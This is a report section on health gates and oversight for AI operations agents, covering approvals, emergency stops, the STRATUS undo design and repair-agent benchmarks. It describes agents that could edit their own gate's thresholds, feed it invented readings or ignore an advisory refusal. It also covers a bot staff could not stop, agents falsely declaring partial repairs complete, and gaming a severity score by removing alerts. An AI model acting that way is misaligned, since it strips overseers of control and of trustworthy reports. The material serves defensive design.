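### When health changes after the check

Even a fresh reading can be out of date by the time the agent acts. Security engineers call this the time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Waiting for approval lengthens the gap between the reading and the action. AWS's *ApprovalAction* describes how the company's operations agent pauses when it needs approval and resumes once a person approves or rejects the action, which could take seconds or hours.

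In the earlier example, five server cells could each handle 1,000 requests a second, so draining one was safe only if total traffic was below 4,000. Suppose traffic is 3,900 when an agent asks to drain a cell, and has reached 4,200 when an engineer approves the request 20 minutes later. The remaining four cells would each have to handle 1,050 requests a second, so a drain that was safe when the agent asked would now overload them.

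*Containing the Autonomous Operator* ties each approval to an exact tool and set of arguments and makes it expire, so an agent can't use approval for draining one cell to drain another, or save it for the next day. However, the approval doesn't depend on traffic, so an unexpired one would still be valid with traffic at 4,200. The enforcement point should read the traffic again immediately before the drain and return the request to the engineer if conditions have worsened.

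Two agents can also pass the same check at the same moment. At 3,500 requests a second, there is enough capacity to drain any one cell, but if the two agents each drain a different cell, the remaining three will each have to handle about 1,167 requests a second.

Google checks for conflicting actions before it carries out a plan. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes a system of agents that repair a large computer network, with locks that let only one agent work on a device at a time. Here, the two agents need to reserve the capacity that the cells share, because they would lock different cells and so neither lock would stop the other agent. The first drain would reserve 1,000 of the 1,500 requests per second of spare capacity, and the gate would refuse the second drain because only 500 would remain.

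Users can't reserve capacity in the same way, and traffic may rise just after the last check, so the gate needs a margin. For example, it could refuse to drain a cell above 3,600 requests a second instead of 4,000.

### Actions already under way

If health gets worse while an agent is working, the gate can let the action finish, pause it or reverse it. The best choice depends on how far the agent has got. A deployment that has reached 25% of servers can usually wait there. A restart can't safely stop halfway, because the gate would block the agent from starting the task it had just shut down. Permission for a restart should cover both the shutdown and the start.

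Long actions need planned stopping points. Suppose an agent is copying 100 million customer records into a new database column. If it works in batches of 10,000, the gate can check health after each batch and pause the agent without leaving a record half-copied. If the agent makes the whole change in one command, cancelling could take as long as finishing, and the database may have to undo the work while already under strain.

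The agents in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* record a device's state before they change it and check the results after each step. After finishing, they run further health checks for a set period and roll the changes back if these fail. A rollback is also a change, so a gate that blocks every change would stop the agent from undoing its own mistake. Permission for the original change should therefore include the rollback, as long as someone has tested the rollback.

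Google requires every agent action to be easy to interrupt, and engineers can pause all of them at once. Its published design doesn't explain how Actus chooses between pausing an action and finishing it when only the health readings change.

### Who can override the gate or edit its rules?

An override lets one action through the gate. A team can let the on-call engineer use one during an emergency, provided that the permission expires and leaves a record. An edit, such as a change to the thresholds, the list of monitored services or the dry-run setting, changes the result for every later action. Edits can usually wait for a second person to review them.

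An agent should not be able to change the rules of the gate that controls it, but some designs make this possible. Datadog lets teams store a gate's rules in the same code as the deployment settings and send them with each request. An agent with permission to edit that code could loosen a threshold in the same change it was trying to deploy. Teams can prevent this by storing the gate in Datadog, with separate access rights, or by requiring a person to review changes to the rules.

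In Devineni's published code, the program that calls the gate also supplies the readings, so an agent could pass the check with an outdated or invented error budget. The gate also returns only a recommendation, which the agent is supposed to follow but could ignore. In Google's design, the control system evaluates production itself and carries out the action, so the agent can't continue after a refusal.

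Jarmak distinguishes advisory reviews, which can record a rejection while the action remains possible, from effective gates, which connect the decision to an enforcement point. Teams can test which one they have by giving the gate a bad health reading and then trying to act through every route open to the agent.

The gate also has to identify which actions come from an agent. Google gives its agents separate identities and doesn't let them use their developers' credentials. If an agent acts under an engineer's name, as Amazon's coding tool reportedly did, the gate can't apply stricter rules to it.

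### What commercial products offer

Deployment products already gate releases on live health signals. Datadog's gate checks alerts and can also compare a new version with earlier ones, failing if it finds new kinds of error or a significant rise in the error rate. Whether the deployment then pauses or rolls back depends on the team's own pipeline. Datadog also connects its monitors to GitHub's deployment protection rules, which can hold back a deployment until a check passes.

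These gates apply to any deployment that goes through the pipeline, whether a person or an agent starts it. An agent with direct access to the servers could bypass them. The gates also only pass or fail a deployment, so a team that wants to ask for approval when readings are poor has to build that step itself.

Products that supply the agent mostly set its autonomy in advance. Microsoft's *run modes* describes two main settings for Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults on the company's cloud. In Review mode, the agent asks before making a change. In Autonomous mode, it acts and then reports what it did. Customers choose a mode for each kind of incident or scheduled task, up to a maximum for the whole agent, which is Review by default.

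Microsoft recommends watching the agent's suggestions for two to four weeks, then switching to Autonomous mode for the patterns that staff consistently approve, while keeping Review mode for production incidents. The switch to Autonomous resembles Google's promotion from L2 to L3, but the mode doesn't change when production becomes unhealthy. The choice of mode matters because, according to Microsoft's *execute mitigations*, the agent can run any command in Azure's command-line tool that its permissions allow.

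AWS requires approval for each change its Ops Agent (formerly DevOps Agent) makes. The agent proposes an exact operation, its target and the steps for reversing it. Customers also limit what it can do in each account and with each tool. *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, by the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod, quotes AWS's explanation that the agent's role sets an upper limit on its permissions. Each approval gives the agent temporary access to only the approved operation.

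AWS says the agent checks that an action is safe before running it and confirms afterwards that the problem is gone. Its description doesn't specify which readings the safety check uses, or whether the agent repeats the check after a long wait for approval.

On December 1, 2026, AWS also released a preview of Greenlight, a service for enforcing rules on agents. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the service turns a customer's guidelines into strict rules and uses mathematical logic to prove that agents will stay within them. Such a proof could help with a rule like "never deploy while an incident is open", but it could not establish that someone had remembered to open the incident.

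A team can combine the two kinds of product by giving an operations agent no direct access to production and sending all its deployments through a health-checked pipeline. This setup doesn't cover restarts, traffic changes and other actions that don't pass through a pipeline, but Google's control system does.

### Do health gates reduce harm?

No published experiment seems to compare the same agents with and without a health gate. Google's AI Operator has handled thousands of incidents, but the company hasn't reported how often requests are downgraded or whether downgrading prevents failures. In a controlled test, a different Google tool, which suggests likely causes to engineers during an incident, cut the average time to contain the problem by 10%. Google could presumably test downgrading in a similar way.

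Elastic says its demonstration prevented "a deployment that would have failed", but the demonstration doesn't show this. The servers were not under heavy load. The demonstration's author set the memory limit at 25% to force a block, and one server was using 36% of its memory, far below the 80% that Elastic lists as a warning sign.

The closest controlled comparison is by Dai and colleagues. They caused 11 kinds of fault in Train Ticket, a test application with 41 small services, and tried possible repairs in isolated copies. This gave them 8,320 decisions, and they set aside 15% for the final test. They counted a repair as a "false remediation" if it failed or made things worse.

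| System | Incidents resolved | False remediation rate | Decisions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gate | 78.6% | 11.2% | 36.5% |
| One combined risk score | 76.9% | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| No risk filter | 73.1% | 20.1% | 3.8% |
| Fixed list of repairs | 76.1% | 18.3% | 0% |
| Language model without a gate | 72.4% | 21.4% | 0% |

The full gate cut the false remediation rate by 44% compared with the version without a risk filter. But it also sent nearly ten times as many decisions to people, and incidents that people fixed still counted as resolved.

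The paper doesn't specify whether the false remediation rate is a share of all decisions or only of the repairs the system carried out. If it is a share of all decisions, 17.6% of repairs were wrong with the full gate (11.2 ÷ 63.5), compared with 20.9% without the filter (20.1 ÷ 96.2). Most of the improvement would then come from attempting fewer repairs.

The researchers also compared five systems after adjusting each to send about 34% of decisions to people. The full gate still had the lowest false remediation rate, at 11.4%, while the others ranged from 13.8% to 14.8%. This suggests it was better at choosing which decisions to pass on. The comparison left out the versions with one combined score and no risk filter, so the filter's own contribution remains unclear.

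Tighter limits produced a similar trade-off. Lowering the permitted false remediation rate from 20% to 5% reduced the actual rate from 16.2% to 7.8%, but raised the share of decisions sent to people from 18.4% to 48.2%. The actual rate still exceeded the 5% limit, which the paper describes as a hard requirement.

The experiment mainly tested whether it helps to consider an action's risk and the engineers' workload. The versions with and without the risk filter received the same health readings, so the results can't show how much those readings contributed. Every decision was about repairing a service that was already faulty, so the experiment didn't test whether a gate would help with routine deployments to a healthy one.

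## What may an agent do when the system is already failing?

A gate that blocks changes to an unhealthy system also blocks the agent sent to repair it. Suppose a shop's checkout service rejects every payment because its configuration contains the wrong database address. An agent finds the mistake within two minutes, but correcting it means changing production during an incident. Under the earlier example rules for the checkout service, the agent would have to wait for a person. With a 99.9% SLO, a 20-minute wait would use 46% of the monthly error budget.

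Google's control system avoids this problem by treating an open incident as a reason for its repair agents to act. But an open incident doesn't show that the proposed repair will help, and a failing system often has little capacity left to absorb a mistake. A gate for repair agents therefore has to assess the repair itself, either by the kind of action before it runs or by its result afterwards.

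### Adding change and undoing it

One simple rule is to let the agent undo recent changes but not make new ones. Rolling back a program or switching off a new feature returns the service to a state that recently worked, whereas a patch may contain new faults.

Rollback works well when a recent change caused the failure and the agent acts quickly. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on live copies of online shops and a ticketing service. In one case, a service was set to run a version that didn't exist. An agent rolled the service back three minutes after the fault began, and it recovered within another five minutes.

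Many failures have other causes, though. The test's faults follow the pattern of serious incidents at a large cloud service, where about 53% came from code, configuration and deployment faults. The rest came from sources such as broken infrastructure and failing dependencies. Rollback can't replace a broken machine or add capacity when traffic surges. For these problems an agent has to restart programs, move traffic or add servers. These actions neither undo an earlier change nor introduce new code.

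Bindschaedler (2026), in *Rebooting Microreboot*, offers a finer division, based on what the system can do if an action goes wrong:

| Type of action | If it goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restartable | Run it again | Restart a program |
| Reversible | Apply the opposite action | Add servers |
| Compensatable | Follow a recovery step planned in advance | Drain traffic, then restore it |
| Irreversible | Nothing can undo it | Delete a database table |

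In this design, agents can take only seven actions, such as restarting a service, limiting its traffic or restoring its previous configuration. A separate program checks each plan and carries it out. A person must authorise any irreversible action.

Bindschaedler tested the design by causing faults in a small social-networking application. An action counted as harmful if it made response times or error rates more than 10% worse for over 30 seconds. Agents with ordinary command-line tools caused harm in 27 of 30 incidents, while agents limited to the seven actions caused none in 30 incidents. The agents ran on GPT-4, which is much older than today's models. With only 30 incidents, the true rate of harm for the limited agents could be as high as 12%. In a harsher simulation, the limited agents caused harm in 24% of incidents, which fell to 4% when another agent reviewed their plans.

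An action that is easy to repeat or reverse can still do damage in the meantime. In data from the Chinese company Alibaba, restarting one service would affect a median of eight services and a maximum of 177. A gate therefore needs to check an action's blast radius as well as its type.

### When a rollback does harm

A rollback can remove good changes along with the bad one. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call this the "Intervening Pull Request Problem". Suppose a team releases 50 changes a day, and one of them contains a memory leak that takes a day to cause failures. By then, about 50 later changes are live. If one of them is a security patch, returning to the version before the leak would restore service but reopen the security hole. As agents make more changes, a rollback is likely to remove more.

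Google's engineers propose two alternatives to rollback. One is to put new code behind a feature flag, a setting that can switch off the faulty part alone. This works only if someone added the flag before the failure. The other is to fix forward by having an AI system write and deploy a targeted patch. A rule that allows only rollback would forbid the patch even when it is safer than rolling back.

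Before a rollback, the gate could list every change the rollback would remove. It could then require approval if the list includes a security fix or a database change, and let the agent proceed if the list contains only the faulty change.

Rollback can also do harm when the change being reversed didn't cause the failure. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It (2026)* tests what agents do when someone falsely tells them that their correct work was wrong. In one task, an agent that believes this would return a build system to an older, defective setup. A rule that allows only rollbacks would permit this. A repair agent could make the same mistake if a false alarm coincided with a harmless deployment.

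An action that fails partway can also lead to harm, because the agent may not know which steps took effect. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examined agents whose code had failed after making some of its intended changes. In 30 of 143 cases with a clear outcome (24.6% after weighting the sample), the agent's attempt to recover did harm that remained at the end of the run. Two-thirds of the harmful recoveries repeated something the agent had already done, while others deleted data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. These agents worked in everyday apps rather than production, but a repair agent faces the same uncertainty when a deployment stops halfway.

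### How STRATUS judges a repair by its result

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) instead lets an agent try a wide range of repairs, then keeps or undoes each one according to its effect on the system's health.

STRATUS has four agents. The detection and diagnosis agents can only read information. The mitigation agent makes repairs, and the undo agent reverses those that fail. The system measures how badly production is doing with a severity score:

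severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × violated service agreements + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights (w₁, w₂ and w₃) are positive numbers that set how much each kind of problem counts. A complete crash has infinite severity. If the weights are 1, 3 and 3, a system with three alerts, two violated agreements and one unhealthy machine has a severity of 3 + 6 + 3 = 12.

STRATUS treats each repair as a transaction, a group of commands that it keeps or undoes as a whole:

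1. The mitigation agent records the state of the system.
2. It runs up to 20 commands.
3. It compares the severity with the value at the start. If the severity is the same or lower, the repair stays. If it is higher, or if the system has crashed, the undo agent restores the recorded state.

The paper illustrates the rule with these repairs:

| Repair | Severity before, during and after | Result |
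|---|---|---|
| Move programs off a machine | 12 → 18 → 9 | Keep |
| Stop a program, update it and start it again | 15 → 22 → 11 | Keep |
| Try to update a program with a faulty version | 15 → 24 → 30 | Undo, back to 15 |

### Why the check comes at the end

In the first repair, the agent stops new programs from starting on the machine, shuts down those already there and then adds copies elsewhere. Until the new copies are ready, the service has less capacity, so severity rises from 12 to 18. A gate that checked severity after every command would block the repair after some programs had already been shut down. It would also block the second repair when severity reached 22. Both repairs leave the system healthier than before, but only if the agent can finish them.

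However, users still experience the period at 18 or 22. The rule sets no limit on severity during a repair, short of a complete crash. It also limits the number of commands rather than the time they take, so one slow command can prolong an outage.

A team could add a ceiling on severity. Suppose the gate undid any repair as soon as severity exceeded 1.5 times its starting value. The ceiling would be 18 for the first repair and 22.5 for the second, and both would finish without exceeding it. The gate would undo the third once severity passed 24, instead of letting it reach 30. The paper's numbers are only illustrations, so a team would have to set a real ceiling from its records of past repairs.

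### The no-regression proof and its assumptions

Chen and colleagues call their guarantee Transactional No-Regression. If b is the severity when STRATUS first detects a failure, then severity is never higher than b before or after any transaction. Their proof is by induction, which means showing that the claim holds at the start and that every possible next step preserves it:

- At the start, severity equals b.
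- If an agent only reads information, severity stays the same.
- If STRATUS keeps a repair, the new severity is no higher than the severity before the repair, which was at most b.
- If STRATUS undoes a repair, the system returns to its earlier state, where severity was at most b.

The guarantee is modest. A system whose severity stays at 15 all day satisfies it, and the rule keeps a useless change if severity doesn't rise. An agent could also lower the score by removing alerts without fixing anything.

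The researchers make three assumptions. The first is that only one agent changes the system at a time, which STRATUS ensures with a lock. But the lock doesn't stop human engineers from making changes, traffic from growing or a fault from spreading. Suppose severity is 12 and would rise to 20 without a repair. A good repair holds it to 14, but STRATUS undoes it because 14 is more than 12. If a fault clears up by itself, STRATUS might also keep a harmful change. A canary release avoids this problem by comparing the new version with a baseline. A repair agent could sometimes do the same by treating a few of the failing servers first and comparing them with the rest.

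The second assumption is that undoing a repair restores the earlier state exactly. STRATUS records the agent's changes and reverses them, starting with the latest. It runs on Kubernetes, which manages programs across many servers and keeps a description of how the system should be set up, so restoring an old description usually restores the old setup. STRATUS also rejects commands that it can't undo or replaces them with safer ones, for example by moving a file to a backup instead of deleting it.

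Effects outside the system are harder to reverse. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf (2026)* describes an agent that removed another member from a waitlist while exploring a booking system. When asked to undo this, the agent reported that it couldn't restore the person's place. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult in practice.

The third assumption is that a transaction has at most 20 commands. The proof would work for a transaction of any length, but the limit keeps repairs simpler and stops an agent from holding the lock indefinitely. In the paper's tests, STRATUS solved no problems with a limit of three steps and 53.5% with a limit of ten. Raising the limit above 15 helped agents little.

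### Does undo help agents repair more?

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on two benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, which create faults in test applications. They also ran versions without undo or retries. All the agents below used GPT-4o:

| Agent | AIOpsLab (13 problems) | ITBench (18 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Full STRATUS | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| STRATUS with retries but no undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
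| STRATUS with no retries | 15.4% | 11.1% |
| The benchmark's own agent | 46.2% | 9.2% |

On AIOpsLab, STRATUS solved nine problems with undo and only three without it, which the researchers explain by noting that a failed repair often makes the next one harder. On ITBench, undo made no difference. In eight of the 18 problems, restarting the failing programs cleared the alert, and the benchmark mainly checked whether alerts had cleared. A restart wouldn't normally fix a lasting fault, such as a wrong setting.

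The case for undo therefore rests on six more solved problems in one small benchmark. The success rates also don't show how often each version made the system worse, which is the harm the rule is meant to prevent. The tests used the August 2024 GPT-4o, so the results are weak evidence of how much undo would help current agents.

Results from a newer test are mixed. In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) ran STRATUS with a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 90 problems. STRATUS fixed 78.5%, the highest rate in the test. The researchers, several of whom also worked on STRATUS, credit its ability to undo and retry. But Claude Code, a general coding agent, fixed 75.6% with the same model.

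STRATUS fell behind Claude Code when the researchers added brief, unrelated disturbances, such as a program that crashed and recovered. Its success rate fell to 61.1%, while Claude Code's was 76.3%. A disturbance during a good repair could raise severity and cause STRATUS to undo the repair, though the researchers didn't test this explanation. They also didn't run STRATUS without undo, so how much undo contributes with newer models is unknown.

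### What repair agents got wrong in 2026

Agents often apply the right repair and still fail. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 20 repair tasks in realistic business applications, for a total of 3,000 attempts. To pass, an agent had to restore service under continuing traffic, change only permitted settings and make a lasting repair, for example one that would survive a restart. GPT-6 Astra had the best result, at 64.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 54% across its settings.

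The agent carried out every step of the correct repair in 1,638 attempts, but 672 of them still failed. In 340 of these failures, the agent finished before the service had recovered. Sometimes a queue of delayed work was still clearing, but more often the original fault had left damage such as duplicate records. In another 329, the agent broke a safety rule, often by changing something it had already fixed. For example, in 145 cases it moved a maintenance window to another unsafe time.

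After a full fix, agents that made no further changes passed 69.6% of the time, compared with 53.0% for those that kept making changes. The extra changes may not have caused the failures, because an agent is more likely to continue when the service hasn't recovered. Still, a gate could block an agent's changes for a set period after each repair while letting it read metrics and logs. A rule like STRATUS's should also allow time for queues to clear before it measures severity, or it could undo a correct repair.

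Several faults at once are much harder to repair. In SRE-Marathon, about 60 faults occurred in an hour, with around six active at any time. The test removed each fault after four to 12 minutes. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in time, and the best result came from a fixed set of rules without a language model. One agent identified the right service but tried three other remedies before the correct rollback, which came too late.

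Tian and colleagues also compared each run with one in which nobody intervened. The best agent reduced the number of failed or slow requests by 23%, but the worst increased it by 50%. The agents used relatively cheap models, and faults occurred far more often than normal. The comparison is still useful because a repair agent should at least do better than no agent.

A correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a safe repair. In *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures? (2026)*, Fu and colleagues tested this on 302 incidents and found that between 39.5% and 62.0% of the correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid repair. They also cite a database test in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of problems and the best automated system only 17.9%. Conversely, Clark and colleagues found that STRATUS fixed 61.5% of the problems it had misdiagnosed, partly by trying again when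 a repair failed. A gate should therefore check the proposed action and its result, even when the agent is confident about the cause.

### AI Operator and the emergency stop

Google's AI Operator, which acts alone on minor incidents but needs approval for critical operations, waits after each repair to see whether the alert clears. This reduces the risk that it makes another change before the first has taken effect. But an alert can clear while other damage remains, as the restarts in ITBench showed. Google lists rolling back a harmful repair as an ability of a fully autonomous agent, a level that AI Operator hasn't reached.

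If AI Operator can't find the cause or the incident falls outside its safe limits, it passes the incident to an engineer. It also posts its full investigation history so the engineer doesn't have to start again. Engineers can comment on each step or redirect the investigation before the handoff.

For severe outages, Google has an emergency stop called the "Red Button". It lets engineers pause every agent action in progress, block new ones or require all agents to get approval before acting. The button works through the control system that carries out the agents' actions, so it doesn't rely on the agents to obey.

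*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes an Australian telecommunications company whose incident-management bot repeatedly sent out technicians by mistake. Staff tried to stop the bot, but it continued, at substantial cost. A stop control in the dispatch system could have blocked the bot's new requests, though staff would still have had to recall technicians already on their way.

A pause can also leave a repair half-finished. If engineers pressed the stop button during STRATUS's first example, the system would stay at a severity of 18 instead of reaching 9. The stop button should therefore show what each paused agent was doing and let engineers finish or undo the work. Withdrawing agents' permission to act without approval creates a flood of approval requests, just as downgrading many agents at once does. The button must also keep working when the rest of production is down.

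### Should agents be the first to respond?

In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) argues that agents should respond to alerts before people do. Companies set their alert thresholds high to avoid waking engineers unnecessarily, so they miss many early signs of trouble. An agent can easily examine all of these signs. Tane proposes that agents dismiss false alarms, investigate real problems, fix what they can, and page a person only when they can't work out what is wrong.

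Tane is building a company on this idea, so has an interest in its success. The proposal is more cautious than it first appears. Tane recommends first giving the agent read-only access to one noisy alert and comparing its conclusions with engineers' for two weeks. The agent would apply some fixes automatically and submit others as pull requests for a person to accept or reject.

Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes a similar arrangement for the systems that build and test the company's own code. The agent posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. In one case, an engineer asked it why about 44 tests weren't running. It traced the problem to a feature flag, and the engineer asked a colleague to switch the flag back. Three minutes later, the agent confirmed the fix had worked. When a fix needs new code, the agent usually writes a pull request, which the engineer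 on call reviews, merges and deploys.

This setup gives people an early diagnosis without letting the agent change production by itself. Anthropic sells the product it describes and doesn't report whether incidents became shorter. In Google's controlled test, however, suggested causes sped up incident response.

Hochstein (2026), who writes about software failures, replied to Tane in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. Hochstein expects agents to handle many incidents successfully, but worries that in a complex one they could try several repairs and make things worse before anyone calls an engineer. Engineers would then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents had done, perhaps while the agents were still making changes.

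The argument is that repair agents are a control system, and that more complex control systems can handle more situations but are harder for people to understand. Hochstein cites the crash of Air France flight 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX accidents as failures involving unexpected behaviour by complex control systems. Agents may be especially hard to predict because they can pursue a goal in ways a human colleague wouldn't.

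Hochstein is making a prediction and gives no example of repair agents causing such an outage. But SRE-Marathon shows that agents can make a failing service worse, and the Australian case shows that staff can struggle to stop an automated system.

The disagreement depends largely on whether agents recognise when they need help. Incident-Arena gives some evidence that they often don't. In tasks with more than one fault, agents applied only part of the correct repair in 595 attempts, and declared 549 of these repairs complete. An agent that wrongly judges its repair complete won't page anyone, so Tane's proposal needs a check that doesn't depend on the agent's judgement.

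### What a limit on failed attempts would solve

A gate could count failed repairs itself. After each repair, it would wait and check whether users' requests were succeeding. If the service was still failing after two attempts, the gate would remove the agent's permission to make changes and page an engineer.

Waiting for the service to recover after each attempt can use up most of an error budget. Suppose that each attempt takes three minutes and the gate then waits ten. Three failed attempts would take 39 minutes, which in a full outage is 90% of the monthly error budget for a 99.9% SLO. STRATUS allows nine retries, and all ten attempts would take more than two hours at this pace. For serious incidents, it would be safer to page an engineer immediately and let the agent work while the engineer gets ready.

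But if the limit on retries is too low, agents will miss repairs they could have made. With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved nine of the 13 AIOpsLab problems when it could retry, but only two when it couldn't. In SREGym, STRATUS averaged 1.9 attempts when its diagnosis was right and 3.8 when the diagnosis was wrong. A third attempt suggests that the agent has misunderstood the problem, so that may be a reasonable point to call a person.

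A limit would address Hochstein's concern that people arrive too late. It would also keep engineers and agents from working against each other, as long as the enforcement point blocks every route the agents could use. STRATUS's lock could serve the same purpose if engineers could take it over when they joined. If the system also undid each failed repair, engineers would mostly face the original fault without added mistakes from the agents.

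A limit on attempts can't prevent the first one from doing permanent damage, so irreversible actions would still need approval. Counting attempts separately would also weaken the limit, as it does with circuit breakers, so the gate should count all attempts on the same incident together.

A limit also wouldn't make a complex incident easier to understand. Engineers would need a clear record of what the agents changed and when, and the skill to take over. Papapanagiotou and colleagues consider it counterproductive to preserve manual repair skills that can't keep up with the growth of AI-written code, and they expect engineers to focus on designing safeguards. But if agents handle all the routine incidents, engineers will get less practice before they face the hardest ones. Teams could practise on a test system that an agent has already tried and failed to repair.

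## How do gates and agents misread system health?

A gate can allow a harmful action because a failing system looks healthy, or block a useful one because a healthy system looks like it is failing. Repair agents can make the same mistakes when they judge whether a repair has worked. These mistakes happen even when nobody has tampered with the readings.

### When a failing system looks healthy

Readings take time to collect and process, so they may describe an earlier, healthier state. Suppose readings reach a gate three minutes late. One agent deploys a faulty version of a shop's checkout at 12:00, and another asks to deploy at 12:02. The latest reading describes the service at 11:59, so the gate lets the second agent change a service that is already failing.

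An outdated check helped cause a major outage at AWS in October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that several programs update the address records that other systems use to find DynamoDB, a database service. Before it starts, each program checks once that its plan is newer than the one in use. On October 19, one program ran so slowly that another applied a newer plan before it finished. The slow program then overwrote the newer plan with its old one. A clean-up process deleted the old plan, which emptied the record, and systems that relied on it could no longer connect to the database.

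Missing data can make an unreachable service look healthy. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang et al., 2026) examines a test case in which a shop's inventory service became unreachable. Its traffic soon fell from about 1,450 requests a minute to zero, so it recorded no errors. The errors appeared in the shopping cart service, which was trying to call it. A statistical method for detecting unusual rises ranked the drop in inventory requests second to last among 373 metrics.

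An average can hide one group of users for whom everything fails. Suppose 10,000 people an hour try to pay on a website, and 300 of them use cards from the same bank. If those 300 payments all fail and the rest succeed, the overall failure rate is 3%, so a gate with a 5% limit stays open. The rate may then fall without any repair, as customers of that bank give up.

Some damage doesn't appear in any metric. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that every check compares software with written requirements under assumed conditions, and that the requirements and conditions are both incomplete. For example, a requirement to store and return values may not mention that they must survive a crash. *Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks* (Erman, Francini and Papadis, 2026) warns that a service can keep running in a fallback mode that silently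 skips a policy check. For instance, if a shop's fraud checker stopped working and the checkout accepted every payment, the share of successful payments would go up.

### When a healthy system looks broken

A flaky test sometimes fails at random, even though the code is fine. Suppose that a project has 1,000 tests and each fails by chance once in 1,000 runs. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one test fails is:

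1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A gate that requires every test to pass would block most harmless changes. Rerunning each failed test, and blocking the change only if the test fails again, would reduce false blocks to about 0.1%. But it would also let through real faults that occur only some of the time. If a timing bug makes a test fail in 10% of runs, the test would fail twice in a row only 1% of the time.

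Harmless surges in traffic can also look like faults. Suppose a shop normally receives 1,000 requests a second and 0.1% of them fail, which is 60 failures a minute. When a sale triples its traffic, failures rise to 180 a minute. A gate with a limit of 100 failures a minute would close, even though each request is as likely to succeed as before. Measuring the share of requests that fail would avoid this mistake, but other readings, such as processor use, would still rise.

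People can also misread a drop in a metric. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at a large cloud provider in which active database sessions fell from 391 to 52. The engineer on call blamed the database, but fixing it didn't help. Half an hour later, staff found that one program's processor use had jumped from 1.6% to 98%. Restarting that program ended the incident. The engineer later noted that session counts can vary with load and are not a reliable signal by themselves.

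### Why most of a good gate's stops can be wrong

Harmful changes are rare, so even an accurate gate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that agents and people make 1,000 changes a day, of which five are harmful. A gate catches 90% of the harmful changes and wrongly stops 2% of the others:

- Harmful changes stopped: 5 × 90% = 4.5
- Harmless changes stopped: 995 × 2% = 19.9
- Share of stops that are right: 4.5 ÷ (4.5 + 19.9) = 18%

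The gate makes about 24 stops a day, and roughly 20 of them are mistakes. It is still useful, because only about 0.05% of the changes it lets through are harmful, compared with 0.5% of all changes. Improving its ability to catch harmful changes would barely affect the share of stops that are right, whereas reducing false alarms would help a lot:

| Situation | Harmful changes stopped | Harmless changes stopped | Share of stops that are right |
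|---|---|---|---|
| Original gate | 4.5 | 19.9 | 18% |
| Gate catches every harmful change | 5 | 19.9 | 20% |
| Gate wrongly stops only 0.2% | 4.5 | 2 | 69% |
| Original gate, but 50 changes are harmful | 45 | 19 | 70% |

The last row shows why a gate may seem much better in a test than in daily use. Researchers often include a high proportion of harmful changes in tests to have enough to study. At the 0.23% rate in Meta's data, only about 9% of the original gate's stops would be right.

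### Approval by habit

An engineer who has to review every stop will soon learn that most are false alarms. Reviewing 24 stops a day at 15 minutes each would take six hours. If the engineer approved them all without looking, it would take almost no time, and they would be right 82% of the time.

This habit can make the gate nearly useless. If the engineer examines only one stop in ten and approves the rest, the gate and the engineer together will block at most 0.45 harmful changes a day, or 9% of the total. The gate is as accurate as before, so its statistics wouldn't show the problem.

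There is some evidence for this effect. Meta's engineers came to ignore the company's health checks, and a release manager at Microsoft overrode a correct warning from Gandalf. Google's concern about rubber-stamping is a prediction, and its engineers don't report how often it happens.

A team can measure the habit by occasionally sending reviewers a request that it knows is harmful and that the enforcement point will refuse even if they approve it. It could also make each review quicker by including evidence in the approval request. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a read-only system at Google that does this for alerts. Before an engineer sees an alert, the system spends about two minutes looking for evidence such as recent changes and similar past incidents, and it links each finding to the original data.

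### Cloudflare's outage on November 18, 2025

Errors are especially confusing when they come and go. Cloudflare runs software that estimates whether each website visitor is a bot. The software reads a data file that a database query rebuilds every five minutes, and Cloudflare distributes each new file across its whole network.

Cloudflare (2025) reported that a change to database permissions caused a query to return duplicate entries, which doubled the size of the file it produced. The file exceeded the software's limit of 200 entries, so the software crashed and websites returned errors. Engineers were updating the database gradually, and the query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part. The network could receive either a good or a bad file every five minutes, so the service kept recovering and failing again.

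This behaviour was unusual for an internal fault, so staff at first suspected an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's systems, then also failed, by coincidence. This led some of the team to think an attacker was targeting both.

An automatic test detected the problem at 11:31 UTC, three minutes after customers' traffic began to fail. Engineers first investigated a storage service whose errors were only a symptom, and tried limiting accounts and redirecting traffic. They weren't confident that the data file was the trigger until 13:37, more than two hours after the test detected the problem. They stopped distributing new files at 14:24 and had replaced the bad one by 14:30, which restored most traffic.

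A health gate could have reopened several times during this outage. Suppose half of the database had been updated, so each new file had a 50% chance of being good. The next two files would then have a 25% chance of both being good, so a gate that reopened after two healthy readings, five minutes apart, could easily let agents deploy before anyone had fixed the fault. Requiring six healthy readings over half an hour would reduce that chance to 1.6%. Hysteresis, or waiting for sustained health before reopening, works only if the wait is much longer than the fault's cycle.

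A repair agent could also have drawn the wrong conclusion. If it had restarted a server while the network had a bad file, there would have been an even chance that the next file was good, making the restart seem to have worked.

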